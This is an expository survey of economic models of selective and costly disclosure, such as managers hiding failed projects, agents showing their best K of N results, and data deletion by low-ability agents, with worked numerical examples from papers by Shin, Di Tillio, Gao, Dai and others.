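Suppose ability is uniform between 0 and 1, and showing a score lowers an agent's payoff by c. An agent with score x then gets x − c by showing it. If everyone below x is silent, silence is worth x/2. The two payoffs are equal at x = 2c, so agents with scores below 2c stay silent. If c is 0.1, the worst 20% of scores stay hidden, and if c is 0.5 or more, all of them do.

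Here the evaluator knows that every silent agent has a low score, and rates each of them at 0.1. An agent with a score of 0.15 stays silent even though it is underrated, because correcting the mistake is not worth it.

Costly disclosure can leave agents worse off as a group. When c is 0.1, 80% of agents disclose, at an average cost of 0.08 across all agents, yet the average assessment is 0.5 whether anyone discloses or not. Before learning their scores, all agents would prefer a ban on disclosure, but once they know their scores, the better ones would be worse off staying silent.

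If the cost falls over time, so does the threshold. Zhu suggests that this could explain why firms delay some accounting reports, because a result not worth revealing today may be worth revealing later.

Cost and doubt together raise the threshold for reporting a score more than either does alone. With a cost of 0.1 and a 50% chance that the agent has no score, the threshold is 0.52, compared with 0.20 for the cost alone and 0.41 for the doubt alone. More than half of the agents with a score then hide it.

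### When the agent holds a mixture of good and bad news

An agent with several results can report some and withhold others. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, Shin's 1994 and 2003 papers show that an agent with an uncertain mixture of good and bad news withholds all the bad news.

*Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin, 2006) restates the 2003 model. A firm has N independent projects, each of which succeeds with probability r. Before reporting, the manager learns each outcome with probability a, independently of the others and of whether the project succeeded. The manager can show any known outcome but cannot invent one. Investors know how many projects there are, but not how many outcomes the manager has seen.

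Full disclosure cannot be an equilibrium. If investors believed that the manager reported everything, they would treat each unreported project as undecided and give it the ordinary chance of success, r. The manager could then make a known failure look undecided by not reporting it.

Shin shows that there is an equilibrium in which the manager reports every success and no failures, which he calls the sanitization strategy. A missing project is then either a success that the manager has not yet seen, with probability r(1 − a), or a failure, with probability 1 − r. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the chance that a missing project is a success:

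q = r(1 − a) / (1 − ar)

Suppose there are five projects, r and a are both one half, and the manager reports two successes. Investors should give each of the other three projects a one-in-three chance of success, and so expect three successes in total. Investors who treated silence as uninformative would expect 3.5. If the manager knows that the other three projects have failed, the true number is two and the firm is overrated. If the manager knows nothing about them, the expected number is 3.5 and the firm is underrated. As in Dye's model, managers who hide failures gain at the expense of those who have none to hide.

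As a approaches 1, q falls to zero and investors treat every gap as a failure, which is unravelling again.

A poor report also leaves more uncertainty than a good one. After four reported successes, only one of the five projects is in doubt, but when none are reported, all five are, and the variance of the final number of successes is five times as large. Shin (2003), in *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, derives the testable prediction that share returns should vary more after a poor disclosed outcome than after a good one.

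If investors are also unsure how well informed the manager is, a good report makes the unreported projects look worse. Suppose that a is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, with r still one half. A manager who reports four successes out of five projects is almost certainly well informed, so the unreported project has only a 17% chance of having succeeded. If the manager reports no successes, the most likely explanation is that the manager has learned few outcomes, and each project has a 41% chance of having succeeded.

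Shin calls the strategy of hiding every failure a caricature, and notes that the model has other, more complicated equilibria. Real agents sometimes admit failures. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* describes a model by Dziuda (2011) in which some agents are honest and show everything. Other agents may then include a little bad news to pass for honest ones, but they stop as honest agents become vanishingly rare.

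## Showing the best few results from a known number

An agent with ten results and room for three can fill all three places and still hide seven results, so the evaluator can no longer infer that a result is bad because it was left out. But an evaluator who knows both the total number of results (N) and the number the agent can show (K) knows that seven are missing, and can learn something about them from the three shown.

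### The equilibrium

Milgrom proved in 1981 that for any N and K there is an equilibrium in which the agent shows its K best results. The agent's behaviour and the evaluator's inferences support each other:

- If the evaluator gives a higher rating whenever a shown result improves, the agent gains by swapping any shown result for a better hidden one. It therefore shows its K best.
- If the agent shows its K best, a better display points to a more able agent, provided that single results have the monotone likelihood ratio property. The evaluator is therefore right to give it a higher rating.

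Farina and colleagues had to prove this again for letter grades, because grades can tie and their evaluator cannot see which draw a grade came from.

In this equilibrium, a hidden result can be no better than the worst one shown. Suppose an agent shows three results out of ten from their urns, where able agents draw an A 45% of the time and weak agents 10% of the time. If the agent shows three As, the probability of high ability is 0.93, not far below the face value of 0.99. Two As and a B look almost as good, with a face value of 0.96, but the correct probability is 0.31. The agent would have shown a third A if it had one, so it must have drawn exactly two in ten attempts. That is much closer to the one A expected from a weak agent than to the four or five expected from an able one.

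Leaving places blank is even worse for the agent. If it shows one A and leaves two places empty, the evaluator assumes that the other nine results are all Ds and puts the probability of high ability below one in 100,000. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to fill all three places.

### Why unravelling does not undo it

Suppose each agent has two results but can show only one. Every agent with at least one A shows an A, and the evaluator gives each of them a 0.79 probability of high ability. If they could show both results, agents with two As would get 0.95 and agents with an A and a B would get 0.85, so both groups would like to show more.

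If the evaluator lifted the limit, agents with an A and a second result better than a C would show both. A lone A would then come only from agents whose other result was a C or a D, and would be worth 0.66. Agents with an A and a C would get 0.78 by showing both, so they would do that too. A lone A would then mean an A and a D, which is worth 0.50, and the evaluator would know every agent's results. With the limit in place, this process cannot start, because the agents who would begin it cannot show their second result.

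Theorists often reject an equilibrium that depends on strange beliefs about reports nobody was expected to make. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that this objection does not apply when the agent must show exactly K results, because any K results could be some agent's K best. But the limit must be firm, because if the evaluator is willing to look at extra results, agents will offer them, and the evaluator will then have to be suspicious of any agent who offers none.

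### Taking the choice away from the agent

Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, asked whether an agent who can show only part of its information should be free to choose which part. They proved that rules limiting this freedom can make disclosures more informative and so improve decisions.

*Selected Facts* (Antić and Chakraborty, 2022) describes an agent who has several results, each good or bad, and can reveal only one. The agent wants the evaluator to believe that many of them are good. The evaluator may do best to put the results in an arbitrary order and assume that any result the agent skipped was bad. An agent who reveals the fourth result thereby admits that the first three were bad.

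Suppose, for example, that high-ability agents get a good result 70% of the time, low-ability agents get one 30% of the time, and the two types are equally common. The table gives informativeness under three rules.

| N | Agent shows any one result | Evaluator names one result in advance | Agent shows the first good result in a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
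| 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

When an agent has only two or three results, the evaluator does better to let the agent choose which one to show than to name one in advance. If the agent can't show a good result, the evaluator learns that all of them are bad, which asking about just one wouldn't reveal. With five or more results, nearly every agent can find a good one, so the evaluator does better to name the result in advance.

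The fixed order is best throughout, and nobody has to enforce it if the evaluator lowers its rating for each result skipped, because the agent will then want to show its earliest good result. The evaluator has to be able to tell which result is which, so this works for an examiner with numbered questions but not for an employer looking at three unlabelled designs.

### Two effects of a larger N

In the column where the agent chooses freely, informativeness is higher at N = 2 than the 0.40 that a single result gives, then falls as N increases. Letter grades produce the same pattern. The next table uses the urns again, with one result shown.

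| N | Share of agents showing an A | Probability of high ability after an A | Probability of high ability after a B | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 63% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 94% | 0.53 | below 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 99.7% | 0.50 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |

Farina and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. In the *imitation effect*, more draws give a weak agent a better chance of finding an A and looking like an able one, which makes an A less informative. In the *revelation effect*, an agent who still has no A after many draws is almost certainly weak, which makes a B more informative. With two to four results, the revelation effect is stronger, and the evaluator learns more from the best result than from one drawn at random. By N = 20, a B is strong evidence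 that an agent is weak, but only 6% of agents fail to show an A.

Raising K, the number of results shown, by contrast always helps an evaluator who reasons correctly, because the three best results include the best one and add two more. With ten results to choose from, showing the best three instead of only the best raises informativeness from 0.45 to 0.85. Three random results would give 0.70, so selection from ten helps the evaluator here.

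### When everyone reaches the top grade

In this model, informativeness eventually falls to zero as N grows, however many results each agent shows. If agents show one result, nearly all of them have an A to show by N = 50. Getting three As takes a larger N, so if agents show three results, informativeness is still 0.24 at N = 50. It falls to about 0.03 at N = 100, when almost every agent shows three As.

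Farina and colleagues prove this for any finite set of grades, as long as agents of every ability have some chance of drawing the top one. The size of that chance affects only how long the decline takes. If weak agents drew an A just 1% of the time, 39% of them would have one after 50 attempts and 99% after 500. The conclusion would be reversed if weak agents could never draw an A, because a single A would then prove high ability and a larger N would give able agents more chances to draw one.

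### Scores without a top grade

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen came to a very different conclusion in their 2021 paper *Strategic Sample Selection*. In their main case, each result is a score equal to the agent's ability plus luck. The luck has the same distribution F for everyone and is independent across results. The evaluator knows F and N, and allows for the selection.

Suppose a bad agent has an ability of zero, so its score is pure luck, and a good agent has an ability of one. The evaluator has to accept or reject each agent, and wants to accept no more than 5% of bad agents.

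With normal luck and a standard deviation of 1, the calculation goes as follows.

1. If the agent shows one random score, 5% of bad agents score above 1.64, so the evaluator puts the cutoff there. A good agent passes 26% of the time.
2. If the agent shows the best of ten, far more than 5% of bad agents would pass that cutoff. The evaluator raises it to 2.57, which brings the share back to 5%.
3. A good agent's best score passes the new cutoff 45% of the time.

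The evaluator accepts many more good agents than before and no more bad ones. But with exponential luck, which has a thicker upper tail, the same steps raise the cutoff from 3.00 to 5.28 and slightly reduce the chance of accepting a good agent, from 13.6% to 13.1%.

| N | Normal | Logistic | Gumbel | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 45% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% |
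| 50 | 61% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |

*Chance of accepting a good agent on the best of N scores, when 5% of bad agents pass. Each distribution has a scale of 1. The standard deviations differ, so only changes within a column are meaningful.*

### The condition on the tails

Whether selection helps depends on the function H(x) = −log F(x), which falls towards zero as x rises. The accept-or-reject case shows why.

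1. The best of N scores has the distribution F^N, and −log(F^N) is just N times H.
2. To accept 5% of bad agents, the evaluator chooses the cutoff y at which N·H(y) = −log 0.95.
3. A good agent fails if all its luck is below y − 1, which has probability exp(−N·H(y − 1)). This equals 0.95^R, where R = H(y − 1)/H(y).
4. The evaluator therefore accepts a good agent with probability 1 − 0.95^R.

In the last line, N matters only because a larger N pushes the cutoff y further up the tail. So selection helps if R grows as y rises. R measures how steeply H falls, proportionally, over the last unit before the cutoff. H is called *logconcave* if that proportional fall keeps getting steeper as y rises, and *logconvex* if it keeps getting gentler. As N goes from 1 to 10, R rises from 5.9 to 11.7 under normal luck and falls from 2.85 to 2.73 under exponential luck.

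The theorem of Di Tillio and colleagues extends beyond this example. When one result is shown, a larger N never makes an aware evaluator worse off if −log F is logconcave, and never makes them better off if it is logconvex. This holds for any ability gap, any prior, and any evaluator who wants, in a broad technical sense, to take higher actions for abler agents. Conversely, if −log F is not logconcave, a larger N sometimes makes at least one such evaluator worse off, although the proof treats N as a number that can vary continuously.

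The theorem assumes that luck has a density that is itself logconcave. This excludes power laws, whose tails are thicker than the exponential.

The theorem also holds fixed the number of results that the evaluator sees. An evaluator who saw all ten normally distributed scores would accept 94% of good agents, compared with 45% for one who saw only the best. The best of ten is worth roughly two or three random scores. The theorem therefore doesn't justify hiding results from an evaluator who has time to read them all. It applies to somebody who will read only one anyway, like the examiners in the French *agrégation*, a competition for teaching posts, where candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. If luck is normally distributed, a choice of two would raise the chance of accepting a good candidate from 26% to 31%.

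Di Tillio and colleagues argue that seeing the better of two results and seeing the worse cannot both be less useful to an evaluator than seeing a random one. If a coin toss decides which one the evaluator sees, and nobody says which it is, the evaluator is seeing a random result. Being told which it is can only help, so the better and worse results must be, on average, at least as useful as a random one. When luck is exponentially distributed, the worse result is more useful than a random one. An evaluator who saw the worse of two scores could accept 37% of good agents, compared with 13.6% for a random score, though no agent who wanted to impress would volunteer the worse score.

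### Gumbel luck and wasted effort

The Gumbel distribution is the boundary case. Its H is e^(−x), which falls at the same proportional rate everywhere, so R is always e (about 2.72). As described earlier, taking the best of N Gumbel scores shifts the distribution up by ln N without changing its shape. The evaluator raises the cutoff by the same amount, and nothing else changes.

If results cost money, an agent can lose by being expected to produce many. Suppose the evaluator expects ten results from everyone. A good agent who produces ten passes 13% of the time, but one who produces only one passes 1.4% of the time, because the cutoff still assumes ten. Each agent may therefore feel compelled to pay for ten. Yet if everyone produced a single result and the evaluator knew it, good agents would also pass 13% of the time, so paying for the other nine benefits neither side. In their 2018 draft,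 Di Tillio and colleagues call this a rat race and note that the agent would gain from a binding promise not to take part.

Under other distributions, the agent may gain or lose from selection, even before counting its cost. In the draft's example, luck is normally distributed and the agent shows the better of two scores. Selection then raises the overall chance of acceptance if the evaluator was inclined to reject, and lowers it if the evaluator was inclined to accept. This is because better information mostly helps an evaluator inclined to reject to find good agents, and one inclined to accept to find bad ones.

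### Why grades and scores give different answers

Farina and colleagues find that selection from a large enough pool destroys all information about ability, whereas when luck is normally distributed, selection ends up revealing ability exactly. Both results are correct. They differ because an evaluator can keep raising the cutoff for scores as N grows, but cannot require a grade higher than an A.

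Raising the cutoff is useful only if very high scores are stronger evidence of ability than moderately high ones. This is true when luck is normally distributed. With the ability gap of 1, a score of 2 has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, the same as an A in the urns, and a score of 4 has a ratio of 33. When luck is exponentially distributed, every score above 1 has a ratio of 2.7, so the evaluator gains nothing by raising the cutoff past 1.

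Di Tillio and colleagues make this precise with the *hazard rate*, the density of luck at x divided by the chance that luck exceeds x. As N grows, the best of N scores comes to reveal ability fully if and only if the hazard rate rises without bound as x increases, as it does for the normal distribution. If the hazard rate levels off instead, the evaluator ends up with as much information as a single score with Gumbel luck would give. The logistic and exponential columns therefore both settle at 13.0%, one from below and the other from above.

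A maximum score destroys information when it is the same for everyone. If instead luck has an upper limit, the best of many scores lies just below ability plus that limit, which reveals ability almost exactly. Suppose that luck is normally distributed but the exam has a top mark, three standard deviations above a weak candidate's average. A weak candidate reaches it about once in 740 attempts. The best of ten scores is then still useful, but after 5,000 attempts 99.9% of weak candidates have a perfect score. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, where a treated patient can score only 0, 1 or 2, Di Tillio and colleagues likewise found that selective reporting hurts an evaluator who accepts only when the expected benefit is high.

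In practice, it usually matters more whether N is large enough for weak agents to reach the top of the scale than what happens as N goes to infinity.

### Several results, and other ways of selecting

When the agent shows several results, they are no longer independent pieces of evidence, because the second best cannot exceed the best. Di Tillio and colleagues therefore need a stronger condition. A larger N helps the evaluator if the ratio f/F is logconcave, where f is the density of luck. It hurts if f/F is logconvex and luck has no upper limit. The conclusions for their main examples do not change: normal and logistic luck make selection helpful, exponential luck makes it harmful, and Gumbel luck makes it neutral.

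An evaluator who finds reading burdensome may therefore prefer to limit K. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that if the hazard rate is unbounded and the agent can produce results with very little effort, the evaluator does better by agreeing to read one result, which the agent picks from as many as it likes, than by reading any number of unselected results. The agent does the work of producing the extra information because it wants to look good. The evaluator has to refuse to read more, since otherwise unravelling would lead the agent to show every result.

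Publishing only scores above a cutoff works differently from picking the best. Suppose an evaluator sees one normally distributed score, which is published only if it exceeds a bad agent's average. If the evaluator accepts 5% of bad agents, this cutoff lowers the chance of accepting a good one from 26% to 20%. Both practices fill the record with high scores, but an evaluator who sees the best of ten also learns that the other nine were lower, while a score that cleared a cutoff gives no information about any others.

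Parties with opposed interests can also do the selecting. In some trials, lawyers on each side may reject potential jurors. If a judge will rely on one juror's opinion, the prosecution removes the most lenient candidates and the defence removes the harshest, which leaves the one in the middle. If the random errors in jurors' opinions are normally distributed, the judge learns more from that juror than from one chosen at random.

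### Evaluators who do not allow for selection

All these gains depend on the evaluator moving the cutoff. An evaluator who leaves it at 1.64 when agents show the best of ten normally distributed scores will accept 95% of good agents, but also 40% of bad ones.

An unaware evaluator who leans towards rejection can gain from selection, but not if N is too large. Suppose that good and bad agents are equally common and that accepting a bad one does 3.1 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which makes 1.64 the right cutoff for a single random score. An unaware evaluator then gains a little when agents show the best of two, three or four scores, and loses from five upwards. As N grows, the unaware evaluator eventually accepts everybody, which can be no better than deciding without any evidence. An aware evaluator facing the same agents would approach full information.

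### Do agents always show their best?

Farina and colleagues give several equilibria besides the K-best one for an agent that has two results and can show only one. In one of them, no agent shows anything, and the evaluator keeps the prior. If an agent did show an A, the evaluator would conclude that the agent had low ability. This belief is perverse but consistent, since weak agents sometimes draw As and an able agent cannot prove its ability.

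Another equilibrium is stranger. Suppose that each result is either an A or a B, and that each has a 70% chance of being an A for able agents and a 30% chance for weak ones. Able agents who have an A show it half of the time, while weak agents who have one show it 89% of the time. These rates cancel the able agents' advantage in drawing As, so the evaluator learns nothing from seeing an A. Agents are therefore indifferent about what they show and willing to follow these rates.

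To exclude such cases, Farina and colleagues require the evaluator to respond more favourably to a better display. Every equilibrium that meets this condition has the same outcome as the K-best equilibrium. The condition seems reasonable, and in their laboratory data the average response was higher after the better display in 90% of comparisons.

An agent can have more natural reasons to hold back its best result. *Selected Facts* (Antić and Chakraborty, 2024) studies an agent who wants a yes-or-no decision to go its way and who commits in advance to a rule for choosing which facts to reveal. In one example, a proposal has two aspects, the first worth 0, 1 or 2 and the second worth 0 or 1, and all six combinations are equally likely. The evaluator wants to accept if the total is at least 2, and the agent wants acceptance if it is at least 1. The agent must reveal one of the two values.

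If the values are 2 and 1, the agent's best rule is to reveal the 1 in the second aspect, even though revealing the 2 would prove that the proposal is good. It also reveals this 1 when the values are 0 and 1, a proposal that the evaluator would like to reject. An evaluator who sees the 1 then thinks the two cases equally likely and is just willing to accept. In the same way, the agent pairs 1 and 0 with 1 and 1 by revealing the 1 in the first aspect. The evaluator accepts the proposal in all six cases and is wrong in two of them.

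This understatement does not hurt the good proposal, because the evaluator accepts it either way. An agent who wanted the highest possible grade, and not just a pass, would have shown the 2. The advance commitment also matters little in this example, since an agent who gets its preferred decision in every case has no reason to break the rule. The 2022 draft states a similar finding, that agents who cannot commit and do not always get their way will sometimes understate their case, but its section on the subject is blank and gives no proof.

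The evaluator can respond by naming the aspect that the agent must reveal. If the agent must reveal the first one, the evaluator decides correctly in five of six cases instead of four. Antić and Chakraborty prove that when the agent must reveal a fixed number of aspects, the evaluator can do no better than specifying in advance which ones. This does not hold for every kind of evidence, because when some facts cannot be proved, such as not having a weapon, the evaluator may prefer to leave the agent some choice.

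## When the evaluator does not know how many results exist

The corrections in the last section all used N, the number of results the agent chose from. An employer looking at three designs usually doesn't know whether the designer has made ten or a hundred.

Suppose an agent shows its best grade from the urns, and the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent had one result or fifty. The probability of high ability is then 0.57 after an A and 0.55 after a B. These are close because a B suggests that the agent had only one result, while an A probably came from an agent with fifty. If the evaluator knew that the agent had only one result, the probability after an A would be 0.82, but the agent cannot prove that it has no others.

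Not knowing N, the number of results that exist, can do more damage than selection itself. When the agent has room to show everything it has, unravelling leads it to show every result if the evaluator knows N, but an evaluator who doesn't know N cannot tell whether any results are missing. Dye's model is the smallest case of this.

### Deleting failures until the rest looks complete

In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, Ying Gao studies large data sets, like those that companies submit for drug approval or in merger cases. The agent can delete any observations and show the rest. The evaluator does not know how many observations the agent holds, but knows how likely each number is. In a large enough data set, luck averages out, so an agent's complete data have the proportions that its ability implies.

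Gao gives the example of someone selling a forecasting algorithm. A high-quality algorithm correctly predicts a dry day in 60% of observations, and a low-quality one in 40%. The evaluator can merge the other three outcomes without learning any less, so a correct dry-day forecast counts here as a success and anything else as a failure.

1. A high-ability agent with 600 results has 360 successes and 240 failures.
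2. A low-ability agent with 900 results has 360 successes and 540 failures.
3. If the low-ability agent deletes 300 failures, it is left with exactly the same data as the high-ability agent.

The low-ability agent needs 1.5 times as much data as the agent it imitates, because 60% is 1.5 times 40%. Gao calls this multiple the *distinguishability factor*. It equals the highest likelihood ratio of any single outcome. In the urns it is 4.5, the ratio for an A. With many draws from the urns, an evaluator who recorded only whether each draw was an A would learn as much as one who recorded all four grades.

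The result is what Gao calls an *imitation equilibrium*, in which every agent shows either its complete data or a copy of a better agent's complete data. No other equilibrium is better for the evaluator, and this is the one that arises if agents have a very slight preference for showing all their data.

Every data set the agent presents therefore looks complete. An evaluator cannot detect deletions by looking at the proportions in the data, and needs some prior idea of how much data the agent should have.

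### Who gains and who is doubted

Suppose high and low ability are equally common and no agent holds more than 1,200 results. The number of results an agent holds follows a triangular distribution that peaks at 600. This is Gao's example with a scale added. Each agent shows as many results as it can while keeping 60% of them successes.

An evaluator who sees n results has to compare high-ability agents who hold n with low-ability agents who hold 1.5n. If g(n) is the density of agents holding n results, then

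P(high ability | n results shown) = g(n) / [g(n) + 1.5 × g(1.5n)]

The last term is multiplied by 1.5 because low-ability agents' data sets fall in a range two-thirds as wide, which makes the data sets 1.5 times as dense.

| Results held | High ability: results shown | Probability assigned to high ability | Low ability: results shown | Probability assigned to high ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0.31 | 200 | 0.31 |
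| 600 | 600 | 0.57 | 400 | 0.31 |
| 750 | 750 | 0.80 | 500 | 0.43 |
| 900 | 900 | 1 | 600 | 0.57 |
| 1,050 | 1,050 | 1 | 700 | 0.69 |

If the evaluator knew how much data each agent held, every high-ability agent would get 1 and every low-ability agent would get 0. All low-ability agents therefore gain from the evaluator's ignorance, and those with the most data gain the most. High-ability agents with at least 800 results lose nothing, because a low-ability agent would need 1,200 to imitate them.

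This hurts high-ability agents with little data. One with 400 results or fewer shows everything it has and gets 0.31, below the evaluator's starting estimate of 0.5. Showing nothing would not help, since the evaluator would be at least as sceptical of an empty report.

On average, the evaluator assigns a 0.61 probability of high ability to agents who have it and 0.39 to agents who don't. Informativeness is 0.47, compared with 1 if the evaluator knew N, the number of results that exist. Agents are equally free to delete results in both cases, so the entire loss of informativeness comes from the evaluator's uncertainty about N.

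A rough idea of N can be enough to prevent this deception. Suppose the evaluator knows that every agent has between 900 and 1,200 results. A low-ability agent would then have at most 480 successes and a high-ability agent at least 540, so the evaluator could tell them apart by counting successes. The deception works only if, as far as the evaluator knows, the largest possible N is more than 1.5 times the smallest.

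Larger data sets are not always more convincing. Suppose that most agents hold around 300 or around 900 results, and hardly any hold about 600. If everyone showed as much as they could, a display of 600 results would almost certainly come from a low-ability agent with 900, while a display of 400 would almost certainly be genuine. Agents able to show 600 would then prefer to show 400. In Gao's equilibrium, agents in this range show fewer results than they could, in a way that makes the evaluator trust every size in the range equally.

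### Why an imitator keeps some failures

With more than two levels of ability, an agent has to choose whom to imitate. Gao adds a medium-quality algorithm:

| Outcome | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts dry, stays dry | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Predicts rain, rains | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Predicts rain, stays dry | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Predicts dry, rains | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose an agent wants to imitate a high-quality algorithm with 1,000 results, 100 of which are days when it rained unexpectedly. A low-ability agent needs 1,500 results, while a medium-ability agent needs 2,000 because its algorithm rarely misses rain. If both have the same amount of data, the low-ability agent can therefore pass for a high-ability agent with more results, and may be rated above the medium-ability agent.

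The low-ability agent also has a reason to report those 100 unfavourable days. If it left them out, a medium-ability agent with only 1,500 results could have produced the same display, so the evaluator would have to consider more medium-ability agents as its possible source. In Shin's model, by contrast, the manager hid every failure.

Gao's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Communication and Signaling*, contains the same imitation result as the paper's January 2024 draft. Gao considers two remedies: recording only the outcomes that best separate the abilities the evaluator cares about, and giving the evaluator public information about how the data came about.

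### A public test followed by secret ones

Gao's agents cannot choose what kind of data to collect. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) let the agent design its own tests. At the start, neither the agent nor the evaluator knows the agent's ability. Their example is a drug company that must report a registered trial but can run more trials after approval and withhold the bad results.

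1. The agent chooses a public test, and both sides see the result.
2. The agent learns how many further tests it could run. The evaluator knows only how likely each number is.
3. The agent runs as many of these tests as it likes in secret, and shows whichever outcomes it chooses.
4. The evaluator takes an action.

In the paper's main example, the evaluator can take action 0, 2 or 3, and the agent's payoff equals the action. The evaluator takes action 0 if the probability of high ability is below 1/3, action 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and action 3 if it is above 2/3. Suppose 20% of agents have high ability, and the evaluator takes the higher action at exactly 1/3 or 2/3.

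If the agent could promise not to run any secret tests, its best public test would pass every high-ability agent and half of the low-ability ones. A pass raises the probability of high ability to exactly 1/3, and the evaluator takes action 2. Since 60% of agents pass, the average payoff is 1.2. A test that revealed ability perfectly would give an average of 0.6, because only 20% of agents would get a payoff of 3.

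Now suppose that half of all agents can secretly run a second test after passing the public one, and that this test reveals their ability perfectly. Such an agent shows a good result and gets a 3, but hides a bad one to try to keep its 2.

The evaluator, however, can work out that only one in five agents who pass the public test and then show nothing more has high ability, because half of the high-ability agents have left this group by proving themselves. The evaluator therefore gives these agents a 0. This punishes agents who had no secret test to run and cannot prove that they had none.

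The agent does best with a stricter public test, which passes only 31% of low-ability agents. In the resulting equilibrium:

- A pass on the public test raises the probability of high ability to 4/9.
- Agents with a secret test use one that passes all high-ability agents and 40% of low-ability ones, and they show only passes. A second pass raises the probability to 2/3, which earns a 3.
- Silent agents have exactly a 1/3 probability of high ability, so they keep the 2.

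The average payoff is 1.05. The evaluator is better informed than under the original test, so the agent's inability to promise hurts the agent rather than the evaluator.

A formula in the paper gives the agent's best equilibrium payoff for any chance that it has a secret test:

| Chance that the agent has a secret test | Best average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.17 |
| 50% | 1.05 |
| 67% | 1.00 |
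| 90% | 1.14 |
| 100% | 1.20 |

An agent that is known to have a secret test does just as well as one known to have none.

### Proving that the record is complete

The last row of the table shows that an evaluator can trust a public test result even when the agent can also run a test in secret. Suppose the evaluator knows that the agent can run exactly one secret test. After passing the public test, the agent can run a worthless test, such as one that everybody passes, and show the result. The evaluator learns nothing about ability from this, but learns that the agent has used up its only chance to hide a result. It therefore takes the public result at face value and chooses action 2.

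The agent has good reason to use its test this way. If the evaluator expects a worthless test and sees no result, it can assume the worst and take action 0. An agent that ran a revealing test instead would get 3 one time in three and 0 otherwise, an average of 1, while the worthless test guarantees it 2.

The same method works for any known limit. An agent that can run t extra tests runs t worthless ones and discloses them all. Dai and colleagues prove that when the evaluator knows the limit, the agent does as well in every equilibrium as it would if it could promise to run no secret tests.

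When the evaluator does not know how many tests an agent can run, the agent can run three worthless tests to prove that it could run at least three, but not that it couldn't run a fourth. An agent can prove that it has shown everything only if it can run as many tests as the evaluator thinks possible. An agent with no extra tests is in the worst position, because it cannot run even one worthless test to show good faith. A public register of attempts would give the evaluator the count without relying on the agent.

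If the evaluator puts no upper limit on the number of tests, no agent can prove that its record is complete. There is then always an equilibrium in which the evaluator assumes the worst about any record that leaves room for doubt, and the agent responds by choosing a public test that reveals everything. In the example, this would lower the agent's average payoff to 0.6.

### Beliefs that invite another test

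Whether secret tests cause trouble depends on what the evaluator believes after the public test. Dai and colleagues call a belief *non-credible* if the agent would gain by proving some level of ability that the evaluator still considers possible. In the example, every probability of high ability strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible, because proof of high ability would raise the evaluator's action to 3. A probability of 3/4 is credible because the action is already 3, and a probability of 0 is credible because no test could show that ability is high.

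The main theorem covers settings where the agent always prefers the evaluator to take a higher action, and the evaluator wants to take higher actions for more able agents. If the agent's best public test leads only to credible beliefs, there is an equilibrium in which the agent does no worse with secret tests than with that public test, whatever the evaluator believes about the number of tests. If the public test can lead to a non-credible belief, then under some kinds of uncertainty about the number of tests, the agent does worse with secret tests in every equilibrium, by at least some fixed amount.

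Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, for example, avoids this problem. The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge either certain of innocence or just willing to convict. Further evidence could not give the prosecutor anything better than a conviction, so the judge has no reason to suspect that the prosecutor looked for more and hid what turned up. The problem arises in the three-action example because the middle action leaves the agent something to gain.

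The proof compares agents who have different numbers of secret tests. An agent with one extra test can copy what an agent without it does, then use the extra test to reveal its own ability and show the result only if it is good. In the example, suppose that agents with each number of tests left the evaluator's belief at 1/3 whenever their ability was high. Each additional test would then raise the average payoff by at least 0.2, because the 20% of agents with high ability would gain 1. Sixteen additional tests would raise it by at least 3.2, but no agent can get more than 3. So if the evaluator considers enough different numbers of tests reasonably likely, the original arrangement cannot hold.

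If the evaluator is unsure between only two possible numbers of tests, this may not hurt the agent, even when some beliefs are non-credible. In another of the paper's examples, the public test is uninformative and a third of agents have no secret test. The rest run a secret test and show only a good result. The agents that show nothing are then a mixture of those with bad results and those with no test, in exactly the proportions that the ideal public test would have produced, so the agent gets its full payoff. The paper also shows that when the evaluator is nearly certain of the number of tests, some equilibrium gives the agent nearly its full payoff.

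### Disbelieved proof and costly tests

Arieli and Stewart (2025) found a more favourable result for the agent in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*. Their evaluator is also unsure how many extra tests the agent can run, but there is an equilibrium in which the agent does as well as if it could promise to run none.

Dai and colleagues trace the disagreement to the definition of equilibrium. Arieli and Stewart use *weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which allows the evaluator to believe anything after a move it did not expect. In the three-action example, the evaluator might expect no secret tests. If an agent then proved that its ability was high, the evaluator could refuse to believe it and take action 2. The agent would gain nothing from a secret test, and the original public test would keep its average payoff of 1.2. Dai and colleagues instead require the evaluator to rule out anything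 that the evidence disproves.

Their requirement seems better for verifiable evidence, since an employer who receives a genuine certificate has no reason to disregard it just because it was unexpected. An agent that wants evaluators to trust its public test can therefore take little reassurance from the favourable result.

The model in Felgenhauer and Schulte's *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014) has no public test. As Dai and colleagues describe it, the agent privately runs a series of tests, each with two possible outcomes, and then chooses which outcomes to disclose. The evaluator does not see how many tests the agent ran.

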